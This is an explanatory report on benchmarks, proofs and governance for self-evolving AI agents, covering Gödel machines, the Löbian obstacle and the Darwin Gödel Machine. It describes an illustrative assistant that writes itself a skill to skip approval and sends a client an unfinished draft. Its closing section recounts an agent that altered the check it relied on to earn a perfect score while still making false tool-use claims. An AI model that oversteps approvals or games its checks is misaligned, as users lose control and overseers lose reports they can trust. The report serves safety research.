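# Benchmarks and governance for self-evolving AI agents, and what would count as verifiable safety

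## Self-evolving agents and what a verifiable safety claim must state

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to itself while it works. It may save a memory, write a new tool, reword its own instructions or retrain its underlying language model, and it behaves differently from then on. Developers build such agents so that they can reuse what worked on earlier tasks instead of starting from nothing. But these lasting changes also make it hard to verify that the agents are safe. Safety testing normally happens before release, on the assumption that people will use the same system that was tested. That assumption fails once a self-evolving agent makes its first update.

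### The parts of an agent and how they change

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model by itself answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, software that feeds the model information, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count everything around the model as harness, including instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and the code that connects them. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, also include the sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs that limit and record an agent's actions. An agent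 that can change its harness without restriction can therefore change these too.

An agent can change in four places. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow, meaning the order of the steps and the hand-offs between agents. An update is a lasting change to any of these.

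Suppose a personal assistant drafts a sales report email to the same four colleagues every Friday and sends it once the user approves. The user always approves, and one Friday complains about the extra click. The assistant then writes itself a document-sending skill, which attaches the newest file, addresses it to the people named and sends it without waiting for approval. Some months later, the user asks for help with a contract for a client. The request matches the skill, so the assistant sends the client an unfinished draft. Real agents store shortcuts of this kind. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes Mobile-Agent-E, a smartphone agent that saves reusable action sequences from past tasks as "Shortcuts".

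One turn of the update loop runs like this. The agent Aₜ works on a task and leaves a trace τₜ of what it did. Feedback fₜ arrives from the user, the environment or an automatic grader. From the trace and the feedback, an update mechanism draws up a set of candidate changes Δₜ and selects one of them, δₜ, which may be to change nothing. It then applies the choice:

Aₜ₊₁ = Apply(Aₜ, δₜ)

For the assistant, τₜ is the Friday routine and fₜ is the complaint. The candidates in Δₜ might have included a skill that skips approval only for those four colleagues, but the mechanism selected the broader one. Chen, Feng and colleagues give the selection step two separate inputs: an estimate of how useful a change is and a condition on whether anyone has authorized it. They warn that "utility does not authorize promotion". The complaint is good evidence that approval was a nuisance on Fridays, but no evidence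 that the user would waive it for a contract.

Wei and colleagues require that the system store an accepted change and load it in a later run, so skipping the approval once, for one message, would not have been an update. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill as a reusable update that can be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or the weights. A reviewer can read the assistant's skill file and compare it with last week's. If the same behavior were stored in the weights, the reviewer would have no text to read and might need controlled experiments to find it.

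### Three activities with one name

People use "self-improvement" for changes that carry quite different risks. An agent can edit material that its program interprets, such as skill files, rewrite the program itself, or retrain its model. AI systems can also do the research a company uses to build its next model, which produces a successor rather than changing the running agent. Program code is strictly part of an agent's harness, as skill files are, but Wei and colleagues separate edits to the program from edits to the material it interprets. The distinction matters for safety because a new skill file normally still passes through the existing permission checks, while new code may replace them.

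Recursive self-improvement is the more ambitious idea that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with less and less human involvement. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor entirely on its own, and says this has not happened yet. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the company's new code, but people still chose most of the goals.

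Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, use a different criterion. They call a process recursive only if the mechanism that produces updates itself changes and later updates come from the changed mechanism. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds an instruction to run tests before submitting, it does its job better. If it changes the rule for picking examples for its next round of training, it changes how later versions learn. The process becomes recursive only when the agent replaces the procedure that revises such rules and keeps using the replacement. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) also distinguishes self-evolution, where the updater stays fixed, from recursive self-improvement, where the updater changes too.

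A modest coding agent could therefore meet Pu and colleagues' definition and fall far short of Anthropic's, so a rule about recursive self-improvement has to specify which of the two it covers. Researchers use the label freely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 114 studies. In 90, researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26, they claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, and four of those 26 studies compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget.

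### Why a safety score can expire

An ordinary safety benchmark tests a fixed agent on a fixed set of tasks. Gao and colleagues list the usual measures. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. A harm score grades the agent's output against a written rubric, with partial marks for output that meets only some of the harmful criteria. Completion under policy counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rules.

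The assistant's refusal rate and harm score may not change after it gains its new skill, since the skill has nothing to do with malicious requests. Completion under policy would fall, but only if the test includes sending a file to an outsider and the tester loads the current skill library. Many tests would miss this drop because, as Gao and colleagues point out, most benchmarks reset the agent's state between tasks, which erases the change. Their 2025 survey found no benchmark that tracked safety over extended evolution. Such benchmarks appeared in 2026, including *SEABench* (2026), which compares evolved agents with a paired baseline, the same agent with updating switched off. Safety can also decline without an attacker. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an agent's safety score worsened over more than 800 updates built on harmless tasks.

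Rerunning the test after every update is only a partial remedy. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the checks that decided whether to keep an update agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Those checks measured task performance, where feedback is plentiful, and there is little reason to expect safety checks to do better by default. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an outside program that replayed earlier cases before it let an agent's proposed rule persist. Of the 383 proposals it rejected on replay, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged some protected behaviour. A check that looked only at the original failure would have approved all 211. Performance also declined as rules accumulated, even though each had been approved individually.

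### Benchmark, proof, audit and safety case

Companies and researchers support safety claims with four kinds of evidence, and the differences between them matter more when the system keeps changing. A benchmark measures behaviour on a sample of tasks. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It is the strongest of the four where it applies, but somebody has to write the specification. A rule such as "sends no file without a recorded approval" is far easier to specify for a mail gateway than for a language model.

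An audit is a check by someone outside the work. For self-improving systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng define it more precisely as a check using tasks that played no part in choosing the changes and a grader that does not share the errors of the grader used during development. New tasks graded by the same AI judge that guided the updates meet only the first requirement.

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, an established definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) adopt in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and in such industries the document remains in force and is revised from early design until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the term more narrowly, for a justification centred on the decision to deploy.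 The complaint applies more strongly to a self-evolving agent, because much of what needs justifying has not happened by release day. A good safety case for the assistant might contain a proof about its mail gateway, benchmark results for its model, an audit of both, and an account of how each piece of evidence is kept current.

### What a checkable claim contains

A verifiable safety claim is one that somebody independent can test and find false. For a self-evolving agent it takes this form:

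*Property P holds after every update of class U, in environment E, with error at most e, as established by checker C.*

The sentence "our agent is safe" specifies none of the five. The table lists what is missing and gives a possible version for the assistant.

| Part | What "our agent is safe" leaves open | A version for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P, property | Safe in what respect? | It asks the user before sending any file outside the company |
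| U, updates | After which changes? | Up to 100 additions or edits to the skill library; weights, mail tool and update mechanism stay the same |
| E, environment | Where, and with what access? | Office email and shared folders, including messages from strangers who try to redirect it |
| e, error | How often may it fail, and how sure is anyone? | At most 1 unapproved send in 1,000 such requests, with 95% confidence across all the updates |
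| C, checker | Who established it? | An outside test team with fresh tasks and a mail log that the assistant cannot alter |

The class U is where claims most often turn out narrower than they sound. Pu and colleagues distinguish evidence about a single update, about the later versions that inherit it, and about a changed update mechanism. They cite an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a contaminated benchmark led a self-modifying system to store an instruction to skip checking that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. A claim about a single update does not cover these effects on later versions.

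Error includes both how often the property may fail and how likely the evidence is to mislead. If a tester runs one version of the assistant on 3,000 fresh, representative requests and sees no unapproved send, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a hundred updates produce a hundred new versions, and a 5% chance of being wrong about each makes an error about at least one of them much more likely. Keeping the chance of any such error at 5% takes about 7,600 trials per version with no unapproved send.

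Wei and colleagues derive a rule for a related decision, whether to replace the current version with a candidate. Score each task from 0 (no loss) to 1, and accept the candidate only if

measured change in average loss + √(2 ln(kr/α) / m) < 0

with k candidates in each of r rounds, m fresh tasks per round and an overall chance of error α. With 5 candidates, 100 rounds, 1,000 tasks and α at 5%, the square-root term, the margin that an improvement has to beat, comes to about 0.14. An assistant that fails on 2% of tasks could never clear it, since its failure rate has only two percentage points left to fall. The rule suits large gains in ability much better than rare accidents, for which statisticians have sharper tools. It also assumes tasks that are independent and really are fresh each round, and Wei and colleagues name existing systems that reuse theirs. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving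 Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds the accounting into the agent: every change to itself must pass a gate that issues a certificate against a fixed error budget.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the agent can edit or influence the scoring. An outside checker is a test, program or person that judges an update and that the agent can neither edit nor influence. Wei and colleagues allow an agent to revise its internal critics but never the final assessment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) concludes that if an agent can produce its own qualifying evidence, a spotless record adds nothing to the security guarantee, which then rests only on the fixed limit on what the agent may do.

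A claim in this form can also lapse even if no test has failed. If the vendor swaps in a new model, or the assistant installs a software package that can send mail by another route, the change falls outside U and the old evidence no longer applies to the running system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials cryptographically to its current instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change revokes the credentials until someone reauthorizes the agent. Applied literally, this would stop the assistant every time it saved a note. Avoiding that would require distinguishing harmless notes from new standing instructions, which is difficult.

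## The Gödel machine and proof before every change

The strictest condition for accepting an update is a mathematical proof that the update is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program designed on that principle. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Ren and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, call the design the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. Practical systems use weaker evidence. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, replaces the proof with benchmark tests.

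### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, tries out pairs that consist of a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. Its proofs start from axioms, statements that it may assume. Schmidhuber lists six kinds. They describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the ways the environment may respond, the standard mathematics of probability and text strings, the initial contents of memory (which include the program's own code), and the utility function, the quantity that the machine should maximize. Typically this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

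u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's memory, Env the state of the environment, r the reward at each step and T the last step of its life. Before a rewrite can run, the searcher has to derive a "target theorem" of this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. Setting it to 1 hands control to the candidate program at time t₁, and leaving it at 0 lets the search continue. Only six instructions can alter or check a proof. Five of them add axioms or observed facts, apply rules of inference or do housekeeping, so no invalid step can enter a proof. The sixth, *check*, is the only instruction that can set the switchbit.

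The right-hand side, "keep looking", includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so an improvement fails if waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided that its axioms are consistent. He gives a similar answer to the worry that a first rewrite might lead to destructive later ones. The expected utility on the left-hand side already includes the consequences of those later rewrites, so a proof about the first one covers them too.

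The proof search makes the machine impractical. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives exponentially less to longer ones. A program of 20 instructions, drawn from a set of ten, would get about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof for it to find.

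### Useful is not the same as safe

The target theorem concerns only utility. Suppose the office assistant that learned to skip approval were a Gödel machine. Its utility function awards one point for every click it saves the user and deducts 500 for every document sent to the wrong person, and its axioms set the chance of that error at 1 in 1,000 per message. Skipping approval then gains one point and loses half a point on average, so the machine could prove that it should skip approval. The proof would be correct, but clients would still occasionally receive drafts not meant for them. With a penalty of 5,000 points, the same reasoning would favour asking for approval. A proof of usefulness is a proof of safety only if the utility function captures safety, which here depends on who chose the penalty and how.

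A designer could instead require a second theorem for every rewrite, for example that the new program never sends a file without approval. That would keep the approval rule out of the trade-off. Schmidhuber's framework allows other utility functions, such as one that scores the worst case rather than the average, but it has no separate safety condition.

The guarantee covers any rewrite, which is unusually broad for a safety claim. It has no error rate as long as the axioms are true of the real hardware and environment. Schmidhuber concedes that physical hardware makes mistakes and suggests that a realistic version would work with statements that are true with some probability.

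The checker is a bigger problem, because it is part of the code the machine may rewrite. In an environment that rewards repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher. In a retrospective essay, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber counts even such rewrites as optimal. A designer could put the checker out of the machine's reach, but the optimality argument requires that all the software be modifiable. For safety, a fixed checker looks worth the loss of optimality.

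### Rice's theorem and code that arrives with a proof

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. A regulator therefore cannot have a tool that determines, for every proposed update, whether it is safe.

Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever send a file without approval. For any program Q that cannot itself send files, we could write a new program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, sends a file without approval. Checking the new program with the tool would then tell us whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q, so the tool cannot exist.

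But the theorem only concerns tools that must be right about every program, and engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code there must send a proof that the code meets it. A small checker on the owner's computer goes through the proof and rejects the code if any step fails. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may take ingenuity. The drawback is that the owner also rejects safe programs whose developers couldn't find a proof. The Gödel machine makes the same tradeoff, since it accepts only rewrites that come with a proof.

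The arrangement suits self-evolving agents because the owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### The Löbian obstacle

A harder problem arises when an update changes the part of the agent that judges later updates. The old version then has to approve decisions that it cannot foresee, because the new version is meant to be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

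A toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates the difficulty. A program X is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Saying yes to chocolate represents behaving safely. X can find out whether any given statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

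Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y only if there is a proof in arithmetic that Y is a winner. Would X accept an exact copy of itself?

1. X needs a proof that the copy is a winner.
2. The copy says yes to chocolate, so it remains to prove that every program the copy accepts is a winner.
3. The copy accepts a program only if arithmetic proves that the program is a winner. X therefore needs arithmetic to prove, for every Y, "if arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner".
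4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ itself.
5. Arithmetic would then have to prove that every Y is a winner, including a program that refuses chocolate. It could do that only if it were inconsistent.
6. So the proof does not exist, and X rejects its own copy.

The copy is a winner, assuming that arithmetic proves only true things. X cannot prove that the copy is a winner, because the rule that keeps X safe also stops it from approving another program that follows the rule.

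Löb's theorem has a short proof. It assumes that arithmetic proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "arithmetic proves φ", and shows that arithmetic then proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ, or "if this sentence is provable, then φ". If arithmetic proves L, it also proves □L, and from the two it proves φ. Arithmetic can prove this implication, □L → □φ, and combining it with the assumption gives □L → φ. This is equivalent to L, so arithmetic proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and hence φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science, contain the principles used in this proof and become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves as L does.

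The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove that they are. He suggests that it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it approves are improvements, and proving that in general seems to require the machine to show that its own axioms can be trusted. Rewrites of the part that acts on the world are easier to justify, because the machine can sometimes show directly that the new code does the same job faster.

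### Partial answers

The simplest solution is for the successor to reason in a weaker system that the old version can prove sound. For example, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, can prove that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent. But each generation would then reason in a weaker system than the last, which works against self-improvement.

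*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act. The first agent approves particular conclusions as the successor reaches them, instead of approving all of them in advance. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This is the partial answer closest to ordinary engineering, where a permission check stays fixed while the rest of the system changes.

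Other researchers replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this to show that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once, which no realistic agent could do. The theorem also assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how its code works. They first had to assume that an agent that decides one situation at a time already makes decisions that fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, including that each self-modification changes only one response, and they describe all their results as sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing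 Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the further assumption that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that weighs arguments heuristically, without requiring proofs, could plausibly trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. Nobody yet knows in detail how such a system would work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a successor more intelligent than its maker as a harder version of the whole problem.

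The obstacle may matter less in practice, because a real agent may only need to prove that its successor has a few specific properties, not that its successor's entire system of reasoning is sound. Even a complete theorem of the kind Demski and colleagues seek would show only that an agent has no incentive to change itself, so it would keep any bad properties as reliably as good ones.

### Two properties of an update

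A proof also needs something precise to prove. Consider two properties that a company might want every update of its office assistant to have.

If the operating system enforces a list of an agent's permissions, a short program can check that the new version has no permission the old one lacked. The program confirms that every entry in the new list also appears in the old one, or Perm(new) ⊆ Perm(old). Anyone who repeats the check gets the same answer.

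The other is "it discloses only what the recipient needs". One could try to formalize this by requiring that the recipient of any message needs every fact it reveals. But neither "reveals" nor "needs" has a definition that a program could apply. A draft contract may reveal the company's lowest price through its edit history, even if the text never mentions the price. What the client needs depends on the purpose of the contract, what the client already knows and what the company has promised to others. Lawyers can write exact rules for narrow cases, such as sending a laboratory result only to the doctor treating the patient, but nobody has formalized the general property.

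The company could instead use a rule that can be checked, such as a list of who may receive files from each folder. The assistant could follow that list perfectly and still send an approved client the wrong draft.

The permission check has its own weakness, because its result depends on how somebody worded the old list. If the list contains the entry "send mail", the skill that skips approval adds no permission and passes, but the same skill fails if the entry is "send mail after approval".

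Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but their example supports it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they argue that the exercise did not show the code to be correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and the specification somebody chose.

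### How AI has cut the cost of proof

Until recently, even well-specified properties usually took too much work to prove. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

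The work started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source libraries large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test enters the library through a small program called an entry point. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, turned the expected results for 239 entry points into formal properties. The tests had covered only some inputs, but Claude proved that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The core of Rocq, a proof checker, verified every proof.

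The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their code in one file, running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover multithreading, code loaded while the program runs or misbehaving hardware, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out. A library could also return wrong answers without violating the property. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs, so the proof covers the patched version, not the one people had been using.

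The comparison with seL4 therefore somewhat overstates the gain, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. Even so, a few weeks for 123 libraries is a very large drop in effort. Part of the reason is that programmers had already written the tests, so "does not crash" needed almost no new specification.

OpenNET reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is too much text for anyone to review, but a reviewer needs to trust only the stated properties, the model of the computer and the proof checker.

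Two other projects extended the approach within weeks. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, without modifying its code. They proved much richer properties than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. The agents searched for proofs on their own, but people guided the writing of the specifications. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a far more widely used type of processor than RISC-V. The proof is about the compiled program,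 so it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

An agent's mail gateway, permission checker and update loader are also ordinary programs. An agent could propose a new version of its gateway with a proof that it sends nothing without a recorded approval, and a fixed checker outside the agent could verify the proof before loading the new version. This would be proof-carrying code with an AI system as the sender, and it may now be practical. The proof would not show that the agent attaches the right draft, because that choice comes from the language model, and none of the three projects proved anything about a language model's behaviour. Signed logs can support proofs only about actions an agent has already taken.

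### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme for extending guarantees from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. It requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave things out, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and its simplifications should preferably err on the side of caution.

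These components correspond closely to the parts of a verifiable claim: the property, the environment, the error and the checker. The definition has no separate component for the class of updates, so the world model would have to include a self-evolving agent and all its possible later versions. That brings back the problem of justifying trust in a successor's reasoning. The alternative is to run the verifier again after every update.

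The most serious objection is that the world model may be wrong. A model for a mail gateway mostly has to describe a processor, whose manual defines each instruction, but a model for the whole assistant must also cover colleagues, clients and strangers who write misleading emails. If it is wrong about these people, the guarantee can be false even though the proof is valid, and a proof checker would not detect the error. The programme's answer is a cautious model, which could assume that an incoming email may contain any text. That is enough for "no file leaves the company without approval", because the gateway can enforce the rule whatever the email contains. It does not help with "discloses only what the recipient needs", because that requirement has no formal specification.

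## The Darwin Gödel Machine and tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code and then have to pass programming tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the original Gödel machine's idea of a program that edits itself but dropped the requirement of proof, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change will help. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another, and the only way to find out is to try it. "Darwin" refers to the system's evolution of a population of agents, in which even mediocre agents can produce new versions.

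### One round of the search

Zhang and colleagues started with one deliberately simple agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, which could only overwrite a file completely. The main tests came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each round went like this:

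1. The search program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The search program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to a total of 200.
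5. The child joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

In step 1, each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, so the search is about equally likely to pick either one.

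Step 5 accepts changes much more leniently than the original Gödel machine does. A child can join the archive with a lower score than its parent, and about half of all children were good enough to join. This leniency helped, since the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the top scorer as the parent, the search reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full system. When they dropped the archive and always modified the latest working version, it reached 23.0%. The archive's drawback for safety is that a version with a dangerous flaw stays available as a parent for as long as the search runs.

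The agents could change anything in their own Python code, including their instructions, tools and workflow. They could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules of the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the procedure by which o1 proposed improvements.

### Results in 2025 and since

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now far out of date. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

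The agents made sensible engineering improvements to themselves, adding an editing tool that could replace a particular piece of text and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. The improvements also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

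Several successors have changed how the search works. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 in the two earlier systems they tested. Their system rates an agent by the pooled results of all its descendants, which raised the correlation to 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. Using GPT-5 mini, it improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version that Zhang and colleagues also used. Given how poorly coding scores predicted descendants' performance, it would be rash to assume that an agent's safety score would better predict the safety of its descendants.

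Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a search given an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be could reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. One assumption is that only the final agent's performance counts, so the theorem doesn't cover any harm done by earlier versions.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets agents learn by comparing their own attempts at different tasks, or their attempt and another agent's at the same task. The system raised the Polyglot score of an agent built on a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same agent code scored 96.9% with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In about a year, agents produced by this kind of search went from solving less than a third of the benchmark to nearly all of it, though much of the difference comes from better models.

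*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original system, makes a change that is more important for safety by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Without being told to, the agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. A procedure evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards then produced better agents for grading mathematics. Pu and colleagues count a system as recursively self-improving only if the mechanism that produces its updates also changes, and *Hyperagents* comes much closer to meeting that definition. The language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

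### Safeguards, and what decided survival

Zhang and colleagues took several precautions with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran every agent under a strict time limit and in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the agent's access to the host computer. The agents worked only on coding benchmarks and their own code. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry so the researchers could trace a suspicious feature back to the change that introduced it. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

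But no agent had to pass a safety test to survive. A child entered the archive if it compiled and could edit code, and its chance of becoming a parent then depended on its coding score and its number of children. An agent that had started copying passwords into its log files would still have met both conditions for entry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves safety out, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations, and they suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria.

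The precautions differ in how well they work as the agent is updated. A sandbox limits the damage from any version, even one nobody has examined, as long as the agent cannot change the sandbox. The ancestry record helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Monitoring depends on people keeping up with the code, which gets harder as agents build new features on top of earlier ones.

The successors have mostly kept this arrangement. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access and report no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. Wang and colleagues define an agent's utility as the share of tasks it solves. A verifiable claim about any of these systems could therefore only be about coding ability or the sandbox, because nobody specified a safety property for the agents themselves.

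### A perfect score without a solution

One smaller experiment did use the search to fix a kind of misbehaviour. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and a plausible result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on this problem for 150 rounds, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

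For each task, an agent earned up to one point for making no false claims of tool use. If it made none, it could earn up to one more for actually using tools whenever it called the model, for a maximum of 2.0.

One agent reached 1.67 by working on the problem. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use to make false claims easier to detect, and later changes removed such claims from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still made false claims. The agent had altered something the check relied on, despite being told not to, so the check no longer detected the claims.

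Based on scores alone, the search would have returned the agent that cheated as its best result. Someone had to compare the code change with what the agent did to see that the problem was still there. An agent can cheat this way without intending to deceive, because the search tries many changes and favours those that score well, and breaking the detector scores as well as solving the problem.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. This kind of gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible. But hiding the code could not be enough, because the check still depended on evidence that passed through the agent's own program. An outside checker has to control the evidence as well as the code that evaluates it. Here, the sandbox could have recorded every tool call somewhere the agents could not write to.

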